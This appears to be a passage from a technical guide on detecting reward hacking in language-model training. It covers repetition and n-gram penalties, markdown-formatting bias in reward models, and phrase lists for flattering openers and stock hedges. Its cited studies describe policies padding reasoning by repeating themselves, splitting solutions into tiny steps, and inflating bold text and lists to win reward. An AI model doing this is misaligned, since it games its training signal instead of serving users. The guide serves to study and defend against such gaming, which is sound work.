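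*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) uses the ratio of the longest repeated substring to the whole text. In the inflated rice answer, the longest repeated run of words is "let the rice cool for no more than an hour", which is 10 of the 115 words, or 9%. This measure detects one large copied block but does not detect many small repeats.

### Paraphrase

Suppose the inflated answer ended with this summary instead:

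> In short, freezing works well: wait up to sixty minutes while everything cools, seal your portion inside an airtight pouch before it goes into the freezer, then warm it through so that steam rises.

It gives the same instructions as the original summary in the same number of words, 34. Every measure improves, although the change doesn't help the reader.

| Measure | Plain answer | Inflated answer | Inflated answer with reworded summary |
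|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trigrams | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| Distinct-1 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Longest repeated run | 1 word | 10 words | 2 words |

To catch paraphrase, a rule has to compare meanings. The usual way is to run each sentence through an embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. For sentence $j$ with vector $v_j$, the highest similarity to any earlier sentence is

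$$s_j = \max_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j),$$

and the answer's score is the share of sentences with $s_j$ above a threshold. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) matches each sentence of a model's reasoning to its most similar predecessor in this way, to penalise sentences that add little information. The rule is no longer simple string matching, and it makes mistakes of its own. "Freeze the rice within an hour" and "Don't freeze the rice within an hour" can have very similar vectors.

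A language model can also check for repetition. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that was rewarded for writing critiques of answers that matched human critiques. Late in training, it wrote identical critiques repeatedly. Its reward for matching rose, while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. The developers then told the judging model to check first whether the critiques repeated the same arguments. An n-gram count would have caught the identical critiques, but a judge can also recognise a repeated argument in new wording.

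To detect repetition of the user's words, a rule must compare the answer with the prompt. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" contains three trigrams. The inflated answer uses one of them, "freeze cooked rice", and the plain answer uses none. The rule would wrongly flag answers that have to quote a contract clause the user asked about.

The table shows which rules suit each form, including the phrase-frequency comparison that the end of this section describes.

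| Form | Rules that detect it | Rules that tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim loop | Repeated n-grams, distinct-n, compression ratio | Phrase frequency, if few answers loop |
| Near-verbatim repeat | Short n-grams, sentence similarity | Long n-grams |
| Restatement | Sentence similarity, a judge model | N-gram counts, compression ratio |
| Phrase common to many answers | Phrase frequency against a baseline | Any rule that reads one answer at a time |

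### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Many good answers contain repeated phrases, as do these two invented contract sentences: "The Tenant shall pay the Landlord for any damage to the Property. The Tenant shall notify the Landlord of any damage to the Property." Four of their 22 trigrams (18%) are repeats, nearly as high a share as in the inflated rice answer. Varying the words would make the contract worse, because a reader could suspect that "harm to the premises" means something different from "damage to the Property".

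Other formats score even higher. If a song has three 40-word verses and a 30-word chorus after each, about 27% of its trigrams are repeats, even if the verses have no trigrams in common. A grid of 30 yes-or-no entries, read cell by cell, has 28 trigrams, but at most eight can be different, so at least 71% are repeats. Code also contains many legitimate repeats, such as tests that call the same function with different inputs.

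Developers can remove code blocks and tables before counting repeats. For songs and contracts, a threshold set relative to the reference policy works better, since its songs will also have choruses.

A closing summary is harder to judge, because it wastes the reader's time in a 115-word answer about rice but may be the most useful paragraph after 2,000 words of advice. A share-based rule partly accounts for this, since the 23 repeated trigrams that make up 20% of the rice answer would make up about 1% of the longer one. But the rule can also miss a real fault, such as a 200-token loop that is only 1% of a 20,000-token reasoning trace, so long outputs also need a limit on the absolute number of repeated tokens.

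### Why training produces repetition

When a model is rewarded for quantity, repeating itself is often the easiest way to produce more. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) observed this with a length-dependent reward in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on long reasoning from a stronger model, then trained it on maths problems with a program that checked the final answer. A correct solution scored 2 points if it was very short, falling to 1 at the maximum length. A wrong one scored −10 if it was very short, rising to 0 near the maximum, to encourage longer reasoning on problems the model couldn't yet solve. With enough training, the model lengthened its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

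Their KL coefficient was 0.01, and some arithmetic suggests why that did not prevent the repetition. The maximum length was 14,336 tokens, and the reward follows half a cosine wave from zero length to that maximum. Lengthening a wrong solution from 7,168 to 8,168 tokens therefore raises its reward by about 1.1 points. Once a text has begun to loop, the reference policy also tends to predict that the loop will continue. If it gives the next repeated token a probability of 95% and the trained policy gives it 99.9%, each token adds about 0.046 nats of KL divergence. The penalty for a thousand such tokens is 0.46 points, less than half the reward they add. With a coefficient of 0.1, the penalty would be 4.6 points, which is more than the added reward.

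Experiments with stronger KL penalties are less encouraging than this calculation. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B against a judge model with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and found similar reward hacking at every setting. Removing the penalty may be worse. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning at very large scale, the run without a KL penalty lost nearly all randomness in its outputs and its reward eventually crashed. Neither result measures repetition, but *Ring-Zero* also reports that raising the output limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens produced much longer responses for only a marginal gain in reward, which it attributes to redundant tokens.

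Rewards for individual steps create a similar incentive. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and if the training code adds up the scores, more steps can mean more reward. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems with such a sum plus a reward for correct answers. Its solution to one question began with steps like "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored above 0.95. Later steps were single words such as "ready" and "nothing". These scored only 0.12 and 0.13, but they still added to the total, which reached 146. Accuracy was lower than with the correctness reward alone. To confirm the cause, the researchers repeated an intermediate step in correct solutions, and the altered versions got higher totals than the originals.

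Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, measured the repetition directly, with an n-gram score that runs from 0 to 1. Under two types of process reward model, the reward climbed quickly and accuracy fell while the repetition score approached its maximum. Their alternative gives each step the reward

$$r_t = \log(1 - h_t),$$

where $h_t$ is the estimated probability that step $t$ goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right. This is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. The policy they trained this way avoided the collapse and scored 77.8% on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 71.6% and 72.0% for the other two. A fix from Gao, Xu and colleagues works on the same principle. It subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each step's score and caps the result at zero, $\min(r-\eta, 0)$.

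Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded each of five milestones in a competition problem only once, so repeating an early step earned nothing. They also deducted 0.3 points if a judge model found that the reasoning looped without reaching the right answer.

Rewards based on steps can change how models divide their solutions. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when the reward included the average step score, models split simple operations into many tiny sub-steps to raise the share of correct steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, they put the whole solution into a single step. N-gram rules would miss the tiny sub-steps if their wording differed, but a count of steps per solution would detect both patterns.

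A length reward doesn't always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* trained a model on maths problems using only format and length, without correct answers. Repetition was high at the start, mainly because the model repeated the command that puts a box around the final answer. Repetition fell sharply within 15 training steps and stayed low.

### Penalties for repeated n-grams

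The simplest penalty is proportional to the share of repeats. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, subtracts the share of repeated trigrams from the reward. The inflated rice answer would lose 0.20 points, as much as the system awards for correct formatting. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model that began repeating phrases, which increased its length-based reward. Its penalty also counts repeated trigrams but applies only above a threshold, which allows some ordinary repetition.

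Yeo and colleagues penalised individual tokens. Their code moves a window of $N$ tokens through the answer and records every n-gram it has seen. If the current one has occurred before, each token in the window receives the penalty $P$:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} P & \text{if token } t \text{ lies in an } N\text{-gram that occurred earlier,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The penalty skips the first copy and applies to each token at most once, even if repeated windows overlap. They set $N = 40$ and $P = -0.05$. The inflated rice answer would receive no penalty at this setting because its longest repeated run is only 10 words. With $N = 3$, counting words as tokens, the penalty would cover 31 words and subtract 1.55 points, most of what a correct solution earned in their experiment. A long window is therefore suited to finding loops in reasoning traces, while a short one is better at finding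 padding in chat answers.

Yeo and colleagues found that the penalty shortened the reasoning and improved benchmark results. They also argued that the penalty works best when applied mainly to tokens close to the repeat. A discount factor $\gamma$ controls this by multiplying the penalty by $\gamma^k$ for a token $k$ positions before the repeat. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a token 100 positions before the repeat receives 37% of the penalty, and one 1,000 positions before receives almost none.

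| Discount factor for repetition | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 55.7% | 5.0% | 25.7% | 34.5% |
| 0.999 | 58.0% | 4.6% | 26.0% | 36.5% |
| 0.99 | 57.8% | 3.8% | 24.5% | 33.3% |

The results only partly support this argument. A mild discount beat no discount on three of the four benchmarks, but the stronger one did worse than no discount on three.

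Once a developer trains a policy against an n-gram penalty, the same n-gram count is a poor test for repetition, because the policy can lower it by repeating the same content in different words. Measuring sentence similarity or having people read a sample of answers would give a more independent check.

### Phrases repeated across answers

To find phrases that a model overuses across many answers, Paech and colleagues compare its writing with human writing. For a word or phrase $p$, they compute

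$$\rho(p) = \frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)},$$

where each $f$ is a frequency. They collected 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and removed common function words before counting two- and three-word phrases. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, and "heart hammered ribs" (as in "her heart hammered against her ribs") was 1,192 times as frequent.

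A comparison of 67 models listed the 120 words, 40 two-word phrases and 40 three-word phrases that each model overused most. A pattern had to appear in responses to at least three prompts, so a character's name repeated in one long story would not qualify. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the word lists, and "voice barely whisper" was on 68.7% of the three-word lists. One Mistral model wrote "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

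The very large ratios need some caution because the denominator is tiny for a name that people almost never write, so a small change in the human sample can alter the ratio enormously. The baseline for single words was a general list of word frequencies, while the models were writing fiction, so some of the excess for words like "stammered" may reflect the genre. The phrase baseline is a closer match because it drew on Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books.

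Paech and colleagues also trained Gemma to avoid about 2,000 such phrases and patterns, using a method that adjusts only the token where an unwanted phrase would begin. The patterns became 92% less frequent, and GPT-5's rating of the writing hardly changed, from 67.8 to 68.9 out of 100. Ordinary DPO reduced the patterns by 82%, but the rating fell to 63.0. Judging by GPT-5's ratings, the phrases seem to have contributed little to quality, and the method used to remove them seems to have affected the ratings more than their absence did.

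The researchers' other tool, a sampler, can keep an unwanted phrase when the user asks for it. Whenever such a phrase appears, the sampler backs up and divides the probability of the phrase's first token by a chosen factor. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99. Dividing by 100 leaves 0.0099, still far above the next candidate at 0.0005, so the word stays. A medium setting suppressed 90% of the listed patterns in ordinary stories but allowed them when the prompt explicitly required them. The sampler generated text 69% to 96% more slowly with lists of 1,000 to 8,000 patterns.

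A high ratio to human text doesn't show that reward training caused the habit, because the model may already have had it. To check, developers can replace the human frequency with the reference policy's frequency on the same prompts, after adding a small constant to both counts to avoid dividing by zero. This comparison would detect the spread of "galactic" in the creative-writing policy that Baldo and colleagues trained.

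A phrase can spread during training while the model really improves. Zhang and colleagues counted expressions such as "rethink" and "let's check" per 1,000 tokens. Under their own reward, these expressions became steadily more common as accuracy on MATH-500 rose, so a phrase-frequency flag would have fired on the successful run. The expressions barely increased under the two process reward models that led to repetition.

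## Lists, bold text and other markdown

Markdown formats plain text with markers such as the hyphens and double asterisks in the inflated rice answer. A hash sign at the start of a line makes a header. The user sees the formatted result, but a reward model usually receives the raw markers, and a program can count them as easily as it counts repeated phrases. Deciding when an answer has too much formatting is harder, and so is finding out which markers the reward model scores highly.

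### Counting the markers

Each rule in the table matches a pattern in the raw text.

| Marker | What the rule matches | Plain rice answer | Inflated rice answer | Inflated answer, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List items | Lines that start with a hyphen, asterisk, bullet or number with a full stop, then a space | 0 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Headers | Lines that start with one to six hash signs, then a space | 0 | 0 | 0 |
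| Bold spans | Text between two double asterisks | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Emoji | Characters in the Unicode emoji set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclamation marks | Every exclamation mark | 0 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Links | A label in square brackets followed by an address in round ones, or a bare web address | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The list rule is `^\s*([-*•]|\d+\.)\s` and the bold rule is `\*\*[^*]+\*\*`, both written as regular expressions, the standard notation for text patterns. The final `\s` in the list rule requires a space after the marker, so that a line opening with a bold phrase doesn't count as a list item.

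Researchers count these markers in different ways. Shinoda and colleagues count every double asterisk, which gives 8 for the inflated answer. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) counts bold words, which gives 5. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) treats any run of characters without a space as a word, so the three list hyphens raise the answer's length from 115 words to 118. Any of these counts is usable, but a threshold chosen for one won't suit another.

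Long answers have room for more markers, so a rule should use density rather than a raw count. For marker $m$, with $n_m(y)$ occurrences in an answer of $\ell(y)$ words,

$$d_m(y) = 100\,\frac{n_m(y)}{\ell(y)}.$$

Results from Shinoda and colleagues show how much difference this makes. They had three reward models label pairs of answers, trained Gemma 2 9B on each set of labels with DPO, and counted the double asterisks in each trained model's answers. The table adds a density, the average count divided by the average length.

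| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Double asterisks per answer | Change | Per 1,000 characters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.8 | | 11.2 | |
| GRM | 21.2 | +43% | 13.8 | +23% |
| FsfairX | 18.6 | +26% | 11.6 | +3% |
| INF (70 billion parameters) | 19.8 | +33% | 11.8 | +6% |

Under FsfairX and INF, nearly all the extra bold text came with longer answers, so a flag on the raw count would mostly have duplicated the length flag. Only GRM's labels made the bold text much denser. Adding a length penalty to GRM's scores reduced the count from 21.2 to 18.3, but the answers shrank by a larger proportion, so the density rose to 15.3.

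Density is unreliable for very short answers. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the prompt asks for the category of a news headline. The preferred answer is "Arts & Culture" in bold, and the rejected answer is the same text without bold. One bold span in three words is a density of 33 per 100 words, so a density rule also needs a minimum count, such as three markers.

The threshold should also depend on the prompt. *ReFormBench* (2026), a benchmark on correcting the format of answers, catalogues format features that prompts either require or forbid, from bullet lists to parallel columns of text and translation. A prompt can therefore request a marker, forbid it or not mention it. If $c(x)$ stands for which of these applies, the flag fires when

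$$d_m(y) > \tau_{m,\,c(x)}.$$

The threshold is zero for a marker the user forbids, and no limit is needed for one the user requests. Searching prompts for "list", "bullet points" or "table" will find many requests but not all. "5 Countries that Start with S", another prompt from Zhang and colleagues, asks for a list without using the word, but a search for a number followed by a plural noun would catch it. "Can I freeze cooked rice?" doesn't mention format, so with limits of two list items and two bold spans per 100 words, the inflated answer would trigger both flags.

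### Excess formatting

Formatting is excessive when it does not match the structure of the content. Bullets suit separate items of the same kind, numbers suit steps in a fixed order, and tables suit comparisons of several things on several points. An argument in which each sentence depends on the one before usually belongs in a paragraph.

The list in the inflated rice answer is borderline by this definition. Its three steps are in order, so numbers would suit them better than hyphens, but the plain answer fits them into one readable sentence. The bold labels are clearly excessive, because "Cooling" adds nothing to "Let the rice cool".

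A program can't compare the two structures directly, but it can look for signs of a mismatch:

- a list with a single item
- a header above fewer than 30 words
- bold on more than a fifth of the words
- list items that begin with "because", "however" or "therefore", which suggest that someone has cut an argument into pieces

None of these flags would catch the inflated rice answer, where only 5 of the 115 words are bold. Someone has to read answers like that one to catch them.

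### Which markers judges prefer

Preference data often favours formatted answers. Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 42.8% of the answers that GPT-4 preferred in AlpacaEval comparisons and in 16.8% of those it rejected. In human votes, the figures were 7.6% and 4.5%. In both cases the preferred answers were also longer, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of formatting.

To isolate it, the researchers built counterfactual pairs. They took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, and collected answers from seven open models of 6 to 9 billion parameters. For each marker, they selected 200 answers that contained it and made a second version of each by deleting the marker. Seven models in use in 2024 judged the pairs. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version 50% of the time, with a tie counted as half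 a win.

| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 80.5% | 87.25% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% |
| Pairwise model (Llama 3 8B) | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.25% | 84.75% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 77.75% | 75% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 72% | 58% |
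| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% |

Six of the seven judges preferred bold text, but they disagreed about almost everything else. ArmoRM nearly always chose the bold version and showed no preference for or against lists. FsfairX also preferred bold but chose the version with emoji only 15% of the time. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX that its developers had retrained to remove other biases, had a weaker preference for bold than FsfairX and a stronger one for lists.

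Two of the list figures are doubtful, because a more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo and 82% for Zephyr. Deleting list markers can also run items together and make an answer harder to read, so some preference for lists may be reasonable. With 200 pairs, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so ArmoRM's 55% for emoji could be due to chance.

A win rate also doesn't show how strong the preference is. GPT-4 Turbo called 53% of the list pairs ties, but it picked the list in about 95% of the rest. Most of the reward models output a score and almost never tie, so a tiny gap counts as a full win. As with the padding test, developers who repeat this one should also record the average score gap.

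Formatting can outweigh differences in content. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow. It ranked the more rigorous one higher, but reversed the ranking when the other had bold text. They describe only two such reversals, which is too few to estimate how often this happens.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tested how easily a reward model learns to prefer formatting. They started with 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of prompts that each have several answers scored by GPT-4, and removed every pair containing bold text or lists. Then they added a few pairs in which the formatted version of an answer was labelled as the better one, and trained separate reward models for bold and lists. The table shows how often these models preferred the formatted version.

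| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

An addition of 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. The filtering probably made the reward model more sensitive to these pairs, because the remaining data contained no formatted answers that lost. However, a reward model trained on the ordinary, unfiltered pairs had an even stronger preference, choosing bold 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%.

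Filtering therefore removed most of the bias, but it also deleted 57% of the pairs, and the reward model's accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. The researchers had more success with a version of ODIN, the method described earlier that separates quality from length. Their reward model learns a quality score $r_Q$ and a format score $r_F$, and training adds the penalty

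$$|\rho(r_Q, n_m)| - \rho(r_F, n_m),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of answers and $n_m$ is the count of marker $m$. This pushes the influence of the marker out of the quality score and into the format score.

Only about 3% of the UltraFeedback answers contain bold text, so in many batches every count is zero and the correlation is undefined. The researchers grouped the pairs that contained the marker and skipped the penalty for the others. With this change, the preference fell to 50.5% for bold and 53.0% for lists, and accuracy on the harder chat questions was 72.8%. Without the grouping, a penalty on bold alone cut accuracy on ordinary chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%.

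### What training does with the preference

In the first training experiment, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate five answers to each prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained Llama on that pair with DPO. They tried four reward models, three with added bias and one trained only on the filtered data. All four made bold text and lists more common.

The filtered reward model scored the list version of an answer higher 51% of the time, so it had no measurable preference for lists, yet the policy still wrote more of them. The reward model may have given higher scores to something that tends to accompany lists, such as length or detail. In that case, a flag for lists would be detecting a side effect rather than an exploit.

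The second experiment started from a version of Llama 3 8B that rarely used bold text. The reward model had learned from both kinds of biased pairs, 0.7% for bold and 1.4% for lists. Iterative DPO repeats the procedure with new answers from the updated policy each round. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains directly on the scores.

| Policy | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate | GSM8K maths accuracy |
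|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO produced far more bold text than a single round of DPO on the same number of prompts. A likely reason is that once the policy uses bold a little more often, the reward model has more answers with bold text to choose from in the next round.

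A batch flag for bold would have fired on all three trained policies, but it is hard to tell how much they had improved. Their AlpacaEval win rates at least doubled, but the judge is a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured bold text, as the reward model did. Controlling for length doesn't remove that advantage. The maths scores are a better check because they depend only on the final answer, and they rose under both forms of DPO but fell under PPO. Under DPO, the policy seems to have improved at maths while also learning to use more bold, which the biased reward model encouraged.

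### Later reward models

Later work often uses RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown. In its Easy comparisons the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its Hard comparisons the incorrect answer does. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested six reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and found accuracy of 84% to 92% on Easy but 34% to 54% on Hard.

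These figures combine the effects of length and markdown, since only one of the three Hard pairings keeps the detailed text and varies the markdown. To isolate markdown, Sun and colleagues made 500 pairs of texts that differed only in formatting. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into components that each tend to respond to one thing, and found ten that responded to markdown. Switching these off raised Hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and lowered Easy accuracy by 5.1.

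The reward models relied on these components to different degrees. When the researchers took the components they had found in a Skywork reward model and switched them off in the Tulu reward model, Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its overall accuracy fell from 66.5% to 60.0%.

Wang and colleagues found that some apparent format bias is really length bias. They trained a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs, then calculated a weight for each pair that would improve Hard accuracy when they retrained the model. Pairs tended to get lower weights if the preferred answer was longer or had more bullets or headers. But among pairs whose answers differed in length by fewer than 30 words, the correlation between weight and bullets went from −0.073 to +0.005, and the correlation between weight and headers went from −0.063 to −0.018. Anyone who measures format bias from existing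 answers should therefore compare answers of similar length.

Conversely, a format preference can remain after the length preference has gone. Shinoda and colleagues had each reward model rank five answers to each prompt, then compared the top-ranked and bottom-ranked answers. The table shows how often the top-ranked answer had more of a feature, excluding ties.

| Reward model | Longer | More bold markers | More exclamation marks | More paragraph breaks |
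|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 54.9% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| FsfairX | 63.2% | 67.1% | 52.0% | 57.4% |
| INF | 50.8% | 66.8% | 65.0% | 55.4% |

INF had almost no preference for length, but its preferred answers still had more bold text in two-thirds of cases. The answers also differed in content, so this is weaker evidence than a counterfactual pair would provide. The researchers' correction, CIRM, replaces the activity of neurons that track these features with a typical value. It hardly changed the figures for bold text, which were 65.0% for GRM and 68.3% for FsfairX afterwards. The researchers did not count lists.

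Some developers have reduced these biases by curating the training data. Wang and colleagues report that a series of reward models trained on 26 million selected pairs achieved state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. The 2024 win rates are therefore a poor guide to a current reward model, and its developers need to rerun the test.

### Why one markdown score is not enough

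*MDEval* (2025), which evaluates how well models use markdown, describes a simple score that counts each element, multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. This total can miss an exploit when the reward model rewards one marker and penalises another. Suppose a policy's answers contain one bold span, two exclamation marks and one emoji per 100 words. Training against FsfairX could plausibly change this to four bold spans and no exclamation marks or emoji. With equal weights, the total would stay the same even though bold text had become four times as common.

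Two other policies that Zhang and colleagues measured had the same starting point but ended up formatting their answers differently. One used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, while the other used bold text in only 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. Their developers also used different training algorithms, so the reward models may not fully explain the difference.

The marker can also depend on the kind of question. When *UNMASK* searched RewardBench2 for shortcuts, headers were the main clue in factual accuracy questions, while a didactic opening was a clue in maths questions.

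It makes sense to count each marker separately, as Arena does for headers, bold text and lists when it adjusts its leaderboard for style. A later LMArena post, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds emoji. Before training, developers can make a few hundred pairs of responses per marker that differ only in that marker, then set the tightest thresholds for the markers that raise the score most. The other markers still need a loose limit, because a policy may switch to them if its usual one is penalized.

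*BiasReducer* (2026) builds another test from real votes. It collects pairs in which one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much markdown, but people preferred the shorter one. A reward model that gets many of these pairs wrong probably relies too much on style.

Some formatting habits, such as heavy use of em dashes, involve no markdown. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that this habit is left over from training on markdown and that RLHF can amplify or remove it. The paper reports 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words from GPT-4.1 and none from Meta's Llama models, though the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.5 per 1,000 words before chat training and its chat version produced none. Developers would have to add a count of em dashes to track this habit.

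### Recipes, comparisons and code

Recipes trigger the list rule even though their lists are useful. Suppose someone asks how to make pancakes, and the 120-word answer has six ingredients in bullets and five numbered steps. That is 9.2 list items per 100 words, more than three times the density of the inflated rice answer, but the lists help a cook check quantities and keep their place. The user never mentions a list, so the prompt condition doesn't prevent the flag. A threshold based on the reference policy's answers does, as it does for songs and contracts.

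None of the six rules counts the vertical bars that separate cells in a markdown table, so developers need a seventh rule for lines that start with a vertical bar. Its threshold should again allow for the prompt, because some answers fit naturally into a table. For example, a comparison of three phones on price, weight, battery life and camera contains twelve facts.

A reward model can also favour one particular layout. *Diff Mining* (2026) reproduces a list of 52 reward-model biases from an auditing game, an exercise in which researchers plant a flaw in a model for others to find. One bias favours answering comparison questions with two bulleted lists, titled "compare" and "contrast", that have the same number of bullets. A density measure would miss this, because two lists of four items have as many bullets as a list of six and a list of two. A better rule would track how often answers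 to comparison questions contain two lists of equal length.

In code, the same characters have other meanings. This Python function has no formatting:

```python
# Squared length of the longest side
# of a right-angled triangle
def longest_side_squared(a, b):
    return a**2 + b**2
```

The rules find two headers, because Python comments start with a hash sign, and one bold span, because Python uses a double asterisk for "to the power of". If every run of characters without a space counts as a word, the snippet has 19 words and 10.5 headers per 100 words. As with repeated n-grams, removing code blocks before counting fixes this. Markdown code blocks start and end with a line of three backticks, so they are easy to remove unless the policy omits the backticks.

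Reward models may also rely more on style when they judge code. On RM-Bench's coding questions, Wang and colleagues' reward model was right 52.2% of the time, close to chance, when both answers had the same style. Its accuracy was 73.0% when the correct answer had the more elaborate style and 29.1% when the wrong one did. Their reweighting raised Hard accuracy on chat questions from 29.9% to 65.9%, but Hard accuracy on code reached only 29.4%. Developers can also check code by running it against tests, and formatting in the surrounding text doesn't affect the result.

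## Stock hedges and flattering phrases

A program can find some habits by searching for phrases from a list. The inflated rice answer opens with "Great question!" and later warns that "results may vary depending on your situation". Neither helps the reader freeze rice. But a match doesn't show why the phrase is there. Reward models often score an answer lower when it contains a hedge, so a rise in hedges is weak evidence of an exploit, and a fall can be a warning sign.

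### Building and matching a phrase list

As with markdown markers, it makes sense to count each kind of phrase separately, so each needs its own list.

| List | Typical phrases | Where to search | Matches in the inflated rice answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening compliments | "Great question", "smart of you to" | First two sentences | Both |
| Agreement formulas | "You're absolutely right", "I completely agree" | First two sentences | None |
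| Disclaimers | "It's important to note", "results may vary" | Whole answer | Both |
| First-person hedges | "I'm not sure, but", "I might be wrong" | Whole answer | None |
| Self-praise | "This covers everything you asked for" | Whole answer | None |

The plain rice answer matches no phrase on the lists. None of them includes "I hope this helps!", so a developer who wants to catch closing pleasantries needs another list. The agreement list should contain "you're absolutely right" but not "absolutely" alone, because "Yes, you can absolutely freeze cooked rice" answers a question and doesn't endorse an opinion.

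A regular expression can cover several variants of a phrase at once:

`^(that's an? |what an? )?(good|great|excellent|beautiful) question[!.,]`

The caret limits the match to the start of the answer. The punctuation at the end of the pattern keeps it from flagging an answer that begins "Good question banks for the driving test include". The code should also ignore case and convert curly apostrophes to straight ones before it searches. Even then, the pattern misses phrases such as "Such a thoughtful thing to ask!", because no list can include every variant.

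Counting single words is simpler but less accurate. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (2024) counts hedge words from a published list and treats a higher count as a sign of more uncertainty. If such a list includes "may" and "about", the count will also include "3 May" and "a book about Rome". As with markdown, dividing the count by the length of the response is safer than using the raw count.

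Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used a more careful procedure in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They collected about 125,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models. They read answers, noted expressions of certainty and uncertainty, wrote patterns to match them, and checked 100 random matches by hand. They repeated this six times, until more than 90% of the matches were correct. They ended up with 76 expressions of certainty, which linguists call strengtheners, and 105 of uncertainty, called weakeners. Some phrases fell between the two groups, and people in a later experiment disagreed about how much to trust answers that contained them.

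The order of matching also matters. "I'm not 100% certain" contains "100% certain", so a program that checks for strengtheners first will misclassify it. Zhou and colleagues also warn that other researchers may need to adapt the patterns to different material. For a new policy, a developer can use the phrase-frequency comparison described earlier to find candidate phrases, then read a sample of matches in context.

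### Stock hedges and calibrated uncertainty

A stock hedge can have the same wording as calibrated uncertainty, but it appears whether or not the answer is likely to be right. Calibrated uncertainty is informative because it appears more often on answers that turn out to be wrong.

Suppose two policies each answer 100 questions about when town halls opened. Both get 70 right, and both begin 40 of their answers with "I'm not sure, but I think".

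| Invented policy | Right answers with the hedge | Wrong answers with the hedge |
|---|---|---|
| A | 28 of 70 (40%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| B | 14 of 70 (20%) | 26 of 30 (87%) |

A batch flag reports 40% for both policies. But policy A's hedge is a habit, while policy B's is useful, since 26 of its 40 hedged answers are wrong and only 4 of the other 60 are. The difference between the two hedging rates captures this:

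$$\Delta = P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{hedge} \mid \text{right}).$$

$\Delta$ is 0 for policy A and 67 percentage points for policy B. String matching alone can't compute $\Delta$, because the calculation requires the correct answers. A developer can still measure it on a benchmark with known answers and use the result to interpret hedges elsewhere, provided the policy hedges in much the same way in both settings.

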